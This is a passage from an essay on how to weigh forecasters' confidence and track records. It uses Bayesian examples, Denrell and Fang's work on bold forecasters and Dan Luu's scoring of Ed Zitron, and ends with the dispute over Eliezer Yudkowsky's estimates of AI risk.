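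Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, reaches a similar position from English law. He argues that only a weak form of epistemic authority suits courtrooms and other settings where people must be able to publicly justify relying on experts. A ministry or foundation that spends money based on the warner's estimate is in such a setting.

### Counting the argument twice

A listener who does give some weight to the warner's belief has to avoid using the argument a second time. The correct ratio for the argument and the confidence together is

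ratio of the argument × ratio of the confidence, given the argument.

The second factor is the probability that the warner would be this confident if war were coming, divided by the probability that the warner would be this confident if it were not, given that the warner has this argument in both cases. If the argument fully explains the warner's confidence, the factor is 1 and the listener's probability stays at 9%.

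Suppose the listener mistakenly treats the warner's confidence as fresh evidence, also worth a factor of 10. The odds go from 10:99 to 100:99, or just over 50%. The listener now seems to have checked the warner's number and found it right, but has only counted the same argument twice.

The listener should end at the same probability whether the estimate or the argument comes first. A listener who hears "50%" first may guess that there is a decent argument behind it and move to 5%. When the argument arrives, it explains the confidence that the listener has already allowed for. If nothing else lay behind that confidence, the listener should still end at 9%, rather than multiply the odds by another 10 and reach about 34%.

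People can defer to a forecaster's judgment while believing that the arguments persuaded them. One commenter on *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* suggested that readers may study the arguments and then largely defer to Yudkowsky's weighing of them because of his status, confidence, emotive style, or references to complicated internal models that he often does not explain.

### Knowing that a persuasive case is coming

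Suppose the listener, still at 1%, is about to attend a gifted speaker's lecture on the danger of nuclear war and fully expects to come out at 9%. That expectation is inconsistent with their current 1%, because Bayes' rule implies that a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. This is called conservation of expected evidence.

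For example, suppose a strong argument has a 50% chance of turning up if war is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 10. A listener who starts at 1% should expect to hear one about 5.5% of the time, and would then move to about 9%. The other 94.5% of the time, the lecture will contain no strong argument and the listener should fall to about 0.5%. The weighted average is still exactly 1%. The listener can predict that a small fall is the most likely result, but can't coherently expect their probability to rise on average.

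A listener who is certain that the lecture will be impressive therefore learns nothing when it is, because a gifted speaker would impress them whether or not war was coming. The content can still be informative, because it may be stronger or weaker than the listener expected. Someone who expected ten good points and heard four should lower their estimate of the probability of war, even if each of the four is evidence that war is coming.

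A predictable rise has two possible explanations. The listener may know that sensible people who study the subject tend to end up with a higher probability, and should then raise their own now, before the lecture. Or the listener may expect the speaker's eloquence to sway them regardless of the evidence. Elga discusses an example of the second case in connection with the Reflection Principle, the principle that people should match their present probabilities to the ones they expect to hold later. Bob knows that by midnight he will be drunk and convinced that he can drive perfectly well. He should not adopt that conviction in the afternoon, and he would be wise to hand over his keys. Similarly, the listener can write down before the lecture what kind of evidence would justify 9%.

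### Confidence as evidence of unstated reasons

If someone says there is a 60% chance of a burglary at their house tonight, we naturally conclude that they have seen or heard something. Everyone knows that burglaries are rare, so only strong evidence would lead a sensible person to that number. Perhaps the warner's 50% deserves the same treatment. If the warner also started at 1% and reasons well, their evidence must have a total likelihood ratio of 99. The argument they gave accounts for a factor of 10, so their unstated reasons must account for another factor of about 10, and the listener should move to 50% without waiting to hear them.

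The inference is valid, but it assumes that the warner started at 1% and weighed the evidence correctly. The warner could be just as confident without any unstated reasons if they had started at 9% or tended to overrate arguments. *Learning from Experts* (2008), following Morris, explains that experts see their own probability as a reflection of what they know, while a decision-maker has to treat it as a piece of information. To interpret it, the decision-maker needs a model of how the expert arrives at such numbers, but may have little evidence about the expert's past performance to build one from.

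Suppose, as a rough model, that 100 people all make the warner's argument. Nine of them say 50% because they are confident by temperament, whether or not war is coming. If war is coming, another ten say 50% because they have private evidence strong enough to justify it. If not, only one does. So 19 people say 50% if war is coming and 10 if it isn't, which makes hearing "50%" from one of the hundred 1.9 times as probable if war is coming. Multiplying this by the argument's factor of 10 raises the listener's probability of war from 1% to 16%.

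So confidence is evidence, but in this example it is much weaker evidence than the argument. If nobody were in the merely confident group, confidence would add another factor of 10, and the warner's 50% would be right. If 90 people were in that group, confidence would add almost nothing, and the listener would end at 10%. People who are confident by temperament are probably overrepresented among those who raise an alarm early.

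The listener can also ask the warner what else they know. If the warner gives a new reason, the listener can weigh it directly. If the warner has nothing to add, and neither secrecy nor shortage of time explains it, the warner is less likely to have private evidence, and the 50% loses most of its remaining weight. If the warner says that the reasons are hard to put into words, the listener again has to ask how often the warner's confidence has been justified before. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) recommends giving recipients of expert opinions data on past performance for this purpose, and warns that laypeople who do not know where an expert's competence ends may take the opinion at face value.

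## What a person's past forecasts can show

People usually become known as forecasters because they once predicted something big, such as a crash or a war, when hardly anyone else did. Journalists and investors then ask them what will happen next. The management researchers Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that this is often a mistake, because correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement.

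### How a correct forecast can count against the forecaster

Their explanation is that some people overreact to what they see. A product that does very well in a market test may be very good, or it may have been lucky. Huge successes are rare, so a forecaster who considers all the evidence will assume that luck played a part and will seldom predict one. A forecaster who relies on intuition will take the test result at face value and predict huge successes often, and so is more likely to have predicted the ones that happen.

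A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the sales of new products follow a bell curve, and a big hit is a product that sells more than two standard deviations above the average, as about one in 44 does. Before each launch, two forecasters see the same test result, which equals the product's eventual sales plus a random error that varies as much as sales do. On average, half of any unusual result is luck, so the best forecast is halfway between the test result and average sales. The careful forecaster gives that figure, and the bold forecaster repeats the test result.

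| | Careful forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of big hits predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of "big hit" predictions that come true | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The two forecasters had identical information, but the bold forecaster's average squared error was twice as large, and more than four in five of the bold forecaster's "big hits" were false alarms. Someone who remembered only the big hits would still think the bold forecaster ten times better. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang fears that awards for forecaster of the year could go to "a procession of cranks".

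Denrell and Fang looked for this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the forecasts of professional economists. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that other people remembered the participants in the experiments whose wild bets had paid off, but those participants were on average the worst predictors. He thinks personality led people to make wild predictions in the laboratory, whereas outside it people also make them to get attention. Experiments like these can confirm that overreaction produces lucky hits, but not how common it is among people who warn of disasters.

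The Wall Street Journal asked about 50 economists twice a year to predict figures such as growth, unemployment and inflation. The journalist Keohane (2011) explains in *That guy who called the big one?* that Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005. They defined an outcome as extreme if it was 20% higher or lower than the average prediction, and compared each economist's success at predicting extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, while the others missed by 17.4%.

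One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first for 2005 by predicting higher inflation and growth than his colleagues did. He had visited a company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that people must have money to spend. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings.

The correlation between success at predicting extreme outcomes and average error was 0.53, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The speculator Victor Niederhoffer, who gives this figure on his website Daily Speculations, scorns the study. He asks why Denrell and Fang used only three years of data, and argues that their measure made the correlation inevitable. Economists who often forecast far from the average will catch more surprises but make larger errors the rest of the time.

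Niederhoffer is probably right about the mechanism, but Denrell and Fang propose much the same one. His objection does show that correct forecasts matter here only as a sign of boldness, because a correct forecast can't make anyone's record worse. A listener with an economist's complete record can go by the average error and ignore the famous success, but a listener who knows only about the success has to guess what the rest of the record looks like.

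The study has other limits. It counts fairly mild forecasts as extreme. If the average inflation forecast were 2.5%, a forecast of just over 3% would qualify. The economists gave single figures without probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The three years contained no financial crisis, and a bold pessimist might have looked much better in a survey that ran through 2008.

### Separating the bold from the insightful

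In the interview, Denrell says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". Whether that is true depends on who makes bold predictions. Suppose 1,020 people publish forecasts before a crisis that surprises nearly everyone. Most are careful, some are bold by temperament, and a few have found a real argument that the others neglected.

| Group | People | Share who predicted the crisis | Number who predicted it | Share of all forecasters | Share of those who predicted it |
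|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 900 | 2% | 18 | 88% | 28% |
| Bold | 100 | 30% | 30 | 10% | 47% |
| Insightful | 20 | 80% | 16 | 2% | 25% |

The 64 people who predicted the crisis are almost five times as likely as forecasters in general to be bold by temperament, and about thirteen times as likely to have a neglected argument. A reader would have to go through the work of about 50 forecasters to find one such argument, but only about four of the 64, which is an excellent reason to read them. But three quarters of the 64 had no such argument, and nearly half would have predicted a crisis on very little evidence, so there is also reason to doubt the confidence of any one of them.

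These shares depend heavily on how many bold people there were to begin with. If there had been 10 instead of 100, then 43% of the people who predicted the crisis would have been insightful and only 8% bold.

Past false alarms identify bold forecasters much better than the correct prediction of the crisis does. Suppose that in any quiet year a bold person still has a 30% chance of predicting a crisis, and everyone else has a 2% chance. Only about 3% of the bold would get through ten quiet years without a false alarm, compared with 82% of the others. Among people who predicted the crisis and had no false alarms in ten quiet years, 46% are insightful, 3% are bold, and the rest are careful people who happened to be right.

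A second correct prediction may help or mislead, depending on its subject. If another crisis follows on the same subject and the neglected argument still applies, 58% of the people who predict both will be insightful. If the second crisis has nothing to do with the argument, the insightful have no advantage in predicting it, and 93% of the people who predict both will be bold. Denrell thinks that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. His view fits unrelated subjects better than related ones. He gives the example of an entrepreneur who makes a fortune with one idea and then advises people in other industries. Denrell and Liu (2012) make a similar argument about performance in general in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

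Keohane's main example is the economist Nouriel Roubini. In 2006 Roubini warned an International Monetary Fund audience that the United States faced a housing bust and a severe recession. Many people dismissed him as a crank, and he became famous when he turned out to be right. In January 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. That March he predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600, but it closed the year above 1,115. These misses don't weaken what he had said about housing, which anyone could have examined in 2006. They are a reason to discount the figures he gave afterwards, although Keohane chose them to make a point and doesn't say how many other forecasts Roubini made in those months.

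### Whether pioneers deserve an allowance

The bold group in the example fits Garfinkel's worry that pioneers may have been early only because they were overconfident. Ngo replies that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He thinks that when people in the field have no embarrassing forecasts, it is almost always because they have made no big claims, mostly for lack of early insights of their own. He adds that the production of new ideas is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce a very large share of the valuable ones. In his view, hindsight hides this because an argument looks easy once it is familiar, and readers forget how many foolish things they would have said in the pioneer's place.

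If Ngo is right about the heavy tail, ignoring all 64 people in the example because most of them were bold or lucky would be a serious mistake, since one of the 16 insightful people might be worth more than everyone else combined. His reply is also enough to answer any critic who only lists a pioneer's errors.

Working on new questions means being wrong often, but that doesn't excuse being 99% sure each time. Someone who gives each of ten new ideas a 40% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated on those ten if four of them turn out to be right, even though the other six were wrong. Judging a pioneer's record fairly therefore requires checking how confident they were when they were wrong, as well as counting their errors.

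### Choosing which forecasts to count

A forecaster's record is easy to misjudge if we start from the disasters that happened and ask who predicted them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Its "perfect" forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information. Its "extremist" has the same information but adds two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's is lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

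The bias disappears if the scorer sorts cases by what the forecaster said. To judge someone who warns of crises, the scorer should collect all of that person's crisis predictions and count how many came true.

Scoring only after disasters also rewards exaggeration. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters get the credit if a catastrophe they predicted happens, and lose nothing if it doesn't, because nobody checks the forecast. Forecasters who fail to raise an alarm can face serious consequences. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public. The scientists won their final appeal only in 2015.

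Critics can make the opposite mistake by starting from the failures. In an essay on Yudkowsky, Garfinkel listed several forecasts he considered overconfident. He called the list cherry-picked at the time, and later wrote that he had put down the first examples that came to mind and should have said so. He also took seriously the objection that someone could make an equally bad list for any public intellectual. A scorer can meet that objection by deciding how to collect forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and then collecting other people's forecasts the same way.

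In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu tried to put together a fair list of predictions by Zitron, a writer who has argued for years that AI has stopped improving and that the companies selling it are heading for ruin. Luu had seen a list of Zitron's failed predictions on Reddit and could not tell whether they had been chosen fairly. He asked ChatGPT for a list that didn't favour right or wrong predictions, then checked it against the original posts. He removed some predictions that ChatGPT had misread, usually in a way that made Zitron look wrong, and others that nobody could test.

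One item on the Reddit list shows why the original wording matters. The compiler wrote that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, and counted this as a failure. Zitron had actually written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't count this as a success either, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. Someone could get an excellent Brier score by making thousands of predictions like that at 99.99%, but readers couldn't use the score to judge the forecasts that people repeat.

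Zitron also makes fewer scorable predictions than he used to. Luu quotes him as saying that it isn't very useful to attach things to time, and finds fewer dated statements and many more open-ended ones after that point. This makes his record harder to judge, because a prediction with no date can never be proven wrong or earn him credit.

Two people can score the same predictions very differently. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu reviewed the same predictions and counted 7%. Few real differences between forecasters are that large, so a percentage from a single scorer means little unless readers can see how the scorer judged each claim. Luu suggests that, ideally, each member of a team would score everything independently. Luu also expects to have made several mistakes in the later Zitron review, and says that reading so much bad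 reasoning makes a scorer careless.

### Judging each forecast

A scorer should compare each forecast with what other informed people believed at the time. Suppose most of them gave an event a 5% chance, one forecaster gave it 40%, and it happened. In a simple count of right and wrong forecasts, the 40% forecast is wrong because it was below 50%. But it was eight times the probability the others gave, and by any proper score the forecaster did much better than they did. If the event had not happened, the forecaster would have done somewhat worse than the others, having given that outcome 60% where they gave it 95%.

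This comparison also keeps us from faulting people for sensible forecasts that failed. Denrell suspects that those who expected Elvis or the Beatles to flop were reasonable, given what anyone could have known. Someone who predicted that the Beatles would outsell every other artist would have been right, but without good grounds.

A listener can learn more from the reasons behind a forecast than from its result, especially when there are few results. Luu points out that someone with Zitron's record could have had good reasons that didn't work out, and that someone could be right every time for bad reasons. Luu therefore examines one of Zitron's arguments at length. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", citing an outside tracking firm's estimate that the number of Facebook users had fallen. Most other estimates showed the number rising. Meta's revenue also grew from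 $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, so a small fall in users, even if real, would not have shown that the company was dying.

Luu reached the opposite verdict on another programmer, Steve Yegge. Yegge had scored well, and Luu thought he was better than his score because his reasoning was good and even his misses tended to be in the right direction. Such judgements are open to bias, since people more easily see good reasoning in conclusions they share, but a listener often has nothing else to judge by.

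How much a record matters also depends on how close its subject is to the new question. Sohn's feeling for the American economy was of doubtful value even on that subject, and it gives no reason to trust him on an unrelated one such as volcanoes. Zitron's record bears directly on his future claims about what AI models can do, and less on whether a particular AI company will go bankrupt, although Luu finds that his financial predictions have failed too. No subject is very close to human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no connection with beliefs about long-run catastrophe, and Garfinkel and his critics disagree about how much Yudkowsky's youthful forecasts about nanotechnology reveal about his views on AI.

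Finally, a scorer should try to find out whether the person was giving an independent impression or an all-things-considered view. Ngo complains that scoring public statements favours people who adjust toward everyone else's views before they speak. They look more accurate, although they may have contributed nothing. If others then defer to them, original thinkers lose influence to people who are mostly repeating each other. He has a point, because a person's independent impression will usually be further from the consensus. A fair comparison would be with other people's independent impressions, which they rarely publish.

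This excuse doesn't apply when someone offers a number as a guide to what others should do, or arranges their own life around it, because they are then using it as an all-things-considered view, whatever they call it. Even when the excuse does apply, it doesn't fully explain away a poor record. Someone whose independent impressions are wildly wrong year after year may be an excellent source of ideas, but a listener should not adopt those impressions as probabilities.

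### How many forecasts it takes

Ten forecasts are about as many as most people will ever look up for a public figure, and they reveal very little. Suppose one forecaster is right 90% of the time in the long run and another 70% of the time, which is a large difference in skill. If each makes ten independent forecasts, these are the chances of each result:

| Correct out of ten | Forecaster who is right 90% of the time | Forecaster who is right 70% of the time |
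|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 9 | 39% | 12% |
| 8 | 19% | 23% |
| 7 or fewer | 7% | 62% |

Eight correct forecasts barely distinguish the two forecasters. A score of seven or fewer points to the weaker one, but the better one scores that low about one time in fourteen. If the pass mark is eight, the weaker forecaster will pass 38% of the time. With 30 forecasts, a pass mark of 25 would misclassify each of them only 7% or 8% of the time.

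Ten forecasts can reveal much more about someone who claims to be nearly certain. If a well-calibrated person gives ten independent claims a 99% chance each, two or more will fail only about 0.4% of the time. A listener who finds two failures among ten such claims can therefore be fairly sure that the person is overconfident, but can't tell whether the claims they call 99% likely come true 80% of the time or 50%.

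Luu makes a similar argument about Zitron's tone. When Google forecast that its Gemini assistant would have 500 million users by the end of the year, Zitron called the number so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu treats some of Zitron's statements as expressing at least 99.9999% confidence, which would make a calibrated forecaster wrong at most once in a million times. But Zitron gave no such probability, and people exaggerate when they are being rude. Even a more cautious reading counts against him. If his strongest language meant only 95% confidence, a calibrated forecaster would get three out of ten independent forecasts wrong about 1% of the time.

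Those calculations assume that the forecasts are independent, and Zitron's mostly aren't. Many rested on the belief that AI models could not get much better. When the models did get better, forecasts about products, users and revenue could all fail together, so a dozen failures may amount to one serious error. He kept repeating that error, which is stronger evidence against his judgement than the number of failures. In January 2026 he was still saying that models were basically the same as a year earlier.

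The biologist Paul Ehrlich, whom Luu compares with Zitron, did the same for much longer. In 1971 Ehrlich said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Even money means 50%, so that one failure is no stronger evidence against him than the five peaceful years were against Garfinkel's nuclear warner. But Ehrlich had also said that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct within ten years, and that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. All three forecasts warned of disasters that didn't happen, and in 2015 he said that if he were writing his 1968 book again, his language would be even more apocalyptic.

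### Grading forecasts before they are due

Readers often want to judge forecasts before they come due. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Several people have since graded it. One scorecard, published two years after the essay, lists three of its predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

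The three forecasts on track concern AI's performance at office work, the growth of investment, and the growth of effective computing power. Aschenbrenner had expected more hardware and better algorithms to each multiply effective computing power by about three a year. Nathan Delisle checked the figures in June 2025 and found rough support for that pace, although individual models were up to a factor of three above or below the trend.

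The grader marked only one prediction wrong, that freely downloadable models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would remain private, he was right. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it and because a careful reader in 2024 would have read it that way. One commenter still thought the prediction was not a clear miss, and the grader conceded that the margin wasn't huge.

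A listener can't calculate Aschenbrenner's calibration from any of this, because most of the eight verdicts are provisional and he called his 2027 date "strikingly plausible" instead of giving a probability. The grader also notes that concrete, numerical predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard will be more informative about those than about the strategic claims, which may matter more. The scorecard can still show which parts of the argument have held up so far.

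Provisional verdicts can also go out of date quickly. The essay had sketched AI revenue reaching about $100 billion a year. In March 2026 another reviewer, Jamie Harris, put the most generous figure at about $60 billion, and on the two-year scorecard Aschenbrenner was accordingly well behind. But the writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone by July. The grader had prepared for such reversals by publishing the evidence that would change the verdicts alongside them. The verdict of "wrong" on open models, for example, would go back to "open" if the gap widened to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

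## The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI and human reasoning. He never attended university, and he has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California. Many people who later took up AI safety first learned about it from the Sequences, his long series of online essays. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky has probably spent more time on AI risk than anyone else, and even his critics in the 2022 dispute mostly granted that he had seen something important early.

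### The arguments he developed early

Yudkowsky summarised his case in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He argued that intelligence can serve almost any goal, an idea called the orthogonality thesis. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to hate people, but it could use the atoms in their bodies. Very different goals can lead to the same harmful behaviour, a pattern AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky added that AI systems might gain abilities very quickly, or end up far ahead of people, and concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem to solve.

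One commenter on *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* objected that these premises don't imply anything with high probability. That seems right, since they describe what a machine could want and how fast it might improve. Those possibilities are a good reason to work on the problem, but they don't establish how probable the risk is.

The argument was certainly neglected. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, recalled that even on a fringe mailing list about superhuman AI, many people assumed that any sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be friendly. According to Gwern, Karnofsky had assumed that experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish, but found after moving to San Francisco that they had hardly thought about the question.

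But Bostrom was also a source of these ideas. Another commenter found a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent machine choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that a machine could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally, an early form of the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky also influenced Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter that uses terms and arguments from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

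### The probabilities attached to his name

The discussion of Garfinkel's essay included several figures for Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, but only one was in Yudkowsky's own words.

| Figure | Period | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "around the 50% range" | Early 2010s | Yudkowsky's own later recollection |
| 96% to 98% | 2021 | A commenter's guess about which anonymous survey answer was his |
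| Virtually 100% | 2022 | Garfinkel's summary of Yudkowsky's writing |
| 99.99% | 2022 | A figure a commenter had heard second-hand |
| About 95% | 2022 | Another commenter's guess |

The survey figure is particularly weak. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, pointed out that the answers were anonymous and that only five respondents identified themselves as MIRI researchers.

The commenter who guessed 95% also said that Yudkowsky used numbers like 99.99% for the chance of doom "without miracles", meaning the chance if none of his own claims was too pessimistic. Such a figure leaves out the chance that he is wrong, so it is not his estimate of the risk. Bensinger also guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered view was less extreme than 99.99%.

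A 95% risk leaves humanity one chance in 20 of surviving, while a 99.99% risk leaves one in 10,000. Someone who was at 50% in the early 2010s would need evidence with a total likelihood ratio of 19 to reach 95%, but 9,999 to reach 99.99%. Ten years of rapid AI progress and disappointing safety research might supply a factor of 19, but it's hard to imagine what evidence could supply a factor of 9,999.

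None of these figures comes with a date, so strictly speaking none is a risk estimate. Yudkowsky has been reluctant to forecast dates. He once wrote that he had avoided turning his intuitions about particular years into probabilities because he feared the probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions". Garfinkel, by comparison, put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. Paul Christiano, another prominent AI safety researcher, put the chance of humanity losing control this way at about 20%.

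### Garfinkel's evidence

Garfinkel wrote most of his essay after Yudkowsky published a post about dying "with dignity" on 1 April 2022. The post was serious, though some readers took it for an April Fool's joke. Bensinger later called the title a bad choice, because the post urged people to do whatever would most improve the odds of survival rather than give up. Garfinkel worried about readers who adopted the post's pessimism because Yudkowsky had written it. If Yudkowsky was wrong, they might neglect other dangers, suffer needless anxiety, or make the whole field look irrational.

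Garfinkel's oldest example is a forecast about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought nanotechnology was powerful enough to destroy the planet and was virtually certain that people would deliberately misuse it, so he wanted superhuman AI to come first. Garfinkel understands that this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute, which originally set out to build such an AI itself.

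Yudkowsky wrote most of the essay at 17 and finished it when he was about 20. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, compared the criticism to digging up someone's old high-school essays. Garfinkel disagreed, arguing that few teenagers conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to stop it. He added that the forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one about AI.

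Bensinger defended part of the nanotechnology forecast. He thought the fear was reasonable because a technology that can build almost anything can build weapons, and some people would want to use them. He thought only the timing was clearly wrong, and that Eric Drexler, the leading authority on the subject, had been wrong by about as much. He also noted that Yudkowsky may have meant only that some misuse, rather than extinction, was virtually certain.

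Another commenter doubted that humanity's survival should count against a forecast of extinction, since nobody would be around to observe extinction. Someone else replied with the example of a person tied up next to a device that a friend says has a 50% chance of exploding every minute. If it hasn't exploded after twelve hours, the friend is almost certainly wrong. The commenter conceded the point but remained uneasy about how to treat such forecasters, because someone who predicts the end of the world can never collect on a bet about it.

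Garfinkel's other clear-cut example dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute promoted a new programming language, Flare, for the job and claimed that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky thought that a few brilliant people with the right theory might be enough. Bensinger agreed that it had been very foolish to expect the institute's first untested idea to work. But he and Habryka both noted that the original passage was hedged, and that Yudkowsky had called the date only a guess.

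These are the only examples that Garfinkel considers settled, and they come from the same few years of Yudkowsky's life. They are good evidence that he expected new technology too early, but weaker evidence that he is wrong when he feels nearly certain, because he presented both dates as guesses.

### The 2008 debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky told Hanson that he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team would have a few deep insights and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI would then improve so fast that it could overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected slower progress, spread across many groups, and thought Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and data.

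They also discussed how fast the economy might grow once this happened. When Hanson mentioned growth of twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in a week, Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He suggested it would take some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that. Garfinkel thought even this version needed very strong arguments.

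He found four main arguments in the debate:

- A person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte.
- The brain doesn't look very complicated beside human software.
- A small change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, who do no science at all.
- Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced the human mind.

Garfinkel was willing to accept that a fairly short program could learn to do anything a person can do. But running that program might still take far more computing power than a team in a basement would have. The argument from the genome is therefore little evidence about whether insight or hardware limits progress.

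Modern AI depends on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which favours Hanson. Gwern still thought Yudkowsky had done better. A few dozen lines of code can define a general-purpose system that takes over one specialised field after another, whereas Hanson had expected many separate systems built by experts. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel considers a dead end. Christiano thought Hanson had done better than Yudkowsky on how continuous and widely spread progress had been, but poorly on when powerful AI would arrive.

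Bensinger sided with Yudkowsky overall but faulted him for not foreseeing the success of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, which Shane Legg and Dario Amodei had foreseen. A fair assessment of the debate would therefore score several forecasts separately. Yudkowsky's most distinctive forecast, the small team with modest hardware, looks wrong.

### Arguments treated as nearly decisive

Garfinkel's remaining examples concern the strength of arguments, so no event can settle them. He thought the early case for AI risk had serious gaps at a time when Yudkowsky already put the risk at about 50%. It usually assumed a sudden jump in AI abilities, which many researchers later doubted. Habryka replied that it hardly matters whether AI takes a week or four years to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman, since either would leave too little time. He put the risk above 50% himself and thought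 Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident.

Readers who share Habryka's view of the risk will see no mistake here, while those who share Garfinkel's will see a large one. The example therefore can't help anyone decide between those views based on Yudkowsky's record.

The same applies to coherence arguments. They start from a theorem that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising some quantity. In a 2016 introduction to AI risk, Yudkowsky used such an argument to suggest how advanced AI would behave. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had shown that the theorem alone does not imply dangerous goals. But in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Shah explained that his objection was narrow. People will build AI to achieve things, so it may well have separate beliefs and goals, and danger can follow from those. Yudkowsky might have meant this and summarised it badly.

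Readers added an example from physics. Yudkowsky had called the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics an obvious fact for anyone who properly understood the basics. One physicist agreed with him and thought he deserved extra credit for his confidence. Others answered that a person can be overconfident about something true, for example by claiming 99.99999% certainty when the evidence justifies 99.9%. Yudkowsky had given no figure, so nobody could tell whether he was overconfident in this way. Christiano thought many-worlds was quite likely, but he said Yudkowsky had compared it to the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun, and he considered that comparison a mistake.

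### What Garfinkel conceded and what he kept

Garfinkel later accepted that he had under-supported his central claim, that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers. That claim required weighing Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight against his bad forecasts, but the essay set out only the bad forecasts. Garfinkel wrote that he should have either defended the comparison or presented the essay as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would also have qualified or left out the example about coherence arguments.

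Garfinkel kept the conclusion that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He had originally noticed what looked like such a prediction at every stage of Yudkowsky's career. Habryka objected that Garfinkel's essay gave strong evidence for only one stage, a very early one.

They also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had learned from his mistakes. He had publicly disowned his early work and written a series of essays about his errors, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Garfinkel read these essays as mainly explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to see that a superhuman AI might be dangerous. He could not find a passage where Yudkowsky asked why he had expected nanotechnology by 2010 and what that implied for his forecasts about AI. Yudkowsky may therefore have corrected his early beliefs without changing the habits that produced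 them.

### The defence

Yudkowsky's best-known defenders did not ask anyone to adopt his numbers. Ngo would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, but would adjust for overconfidence. The effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this much better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. But most of the people who moved, like those who moved towards Garfinkel's early warner, stopped well short of Yudkowsky's figure, and some of them were deferring to him.

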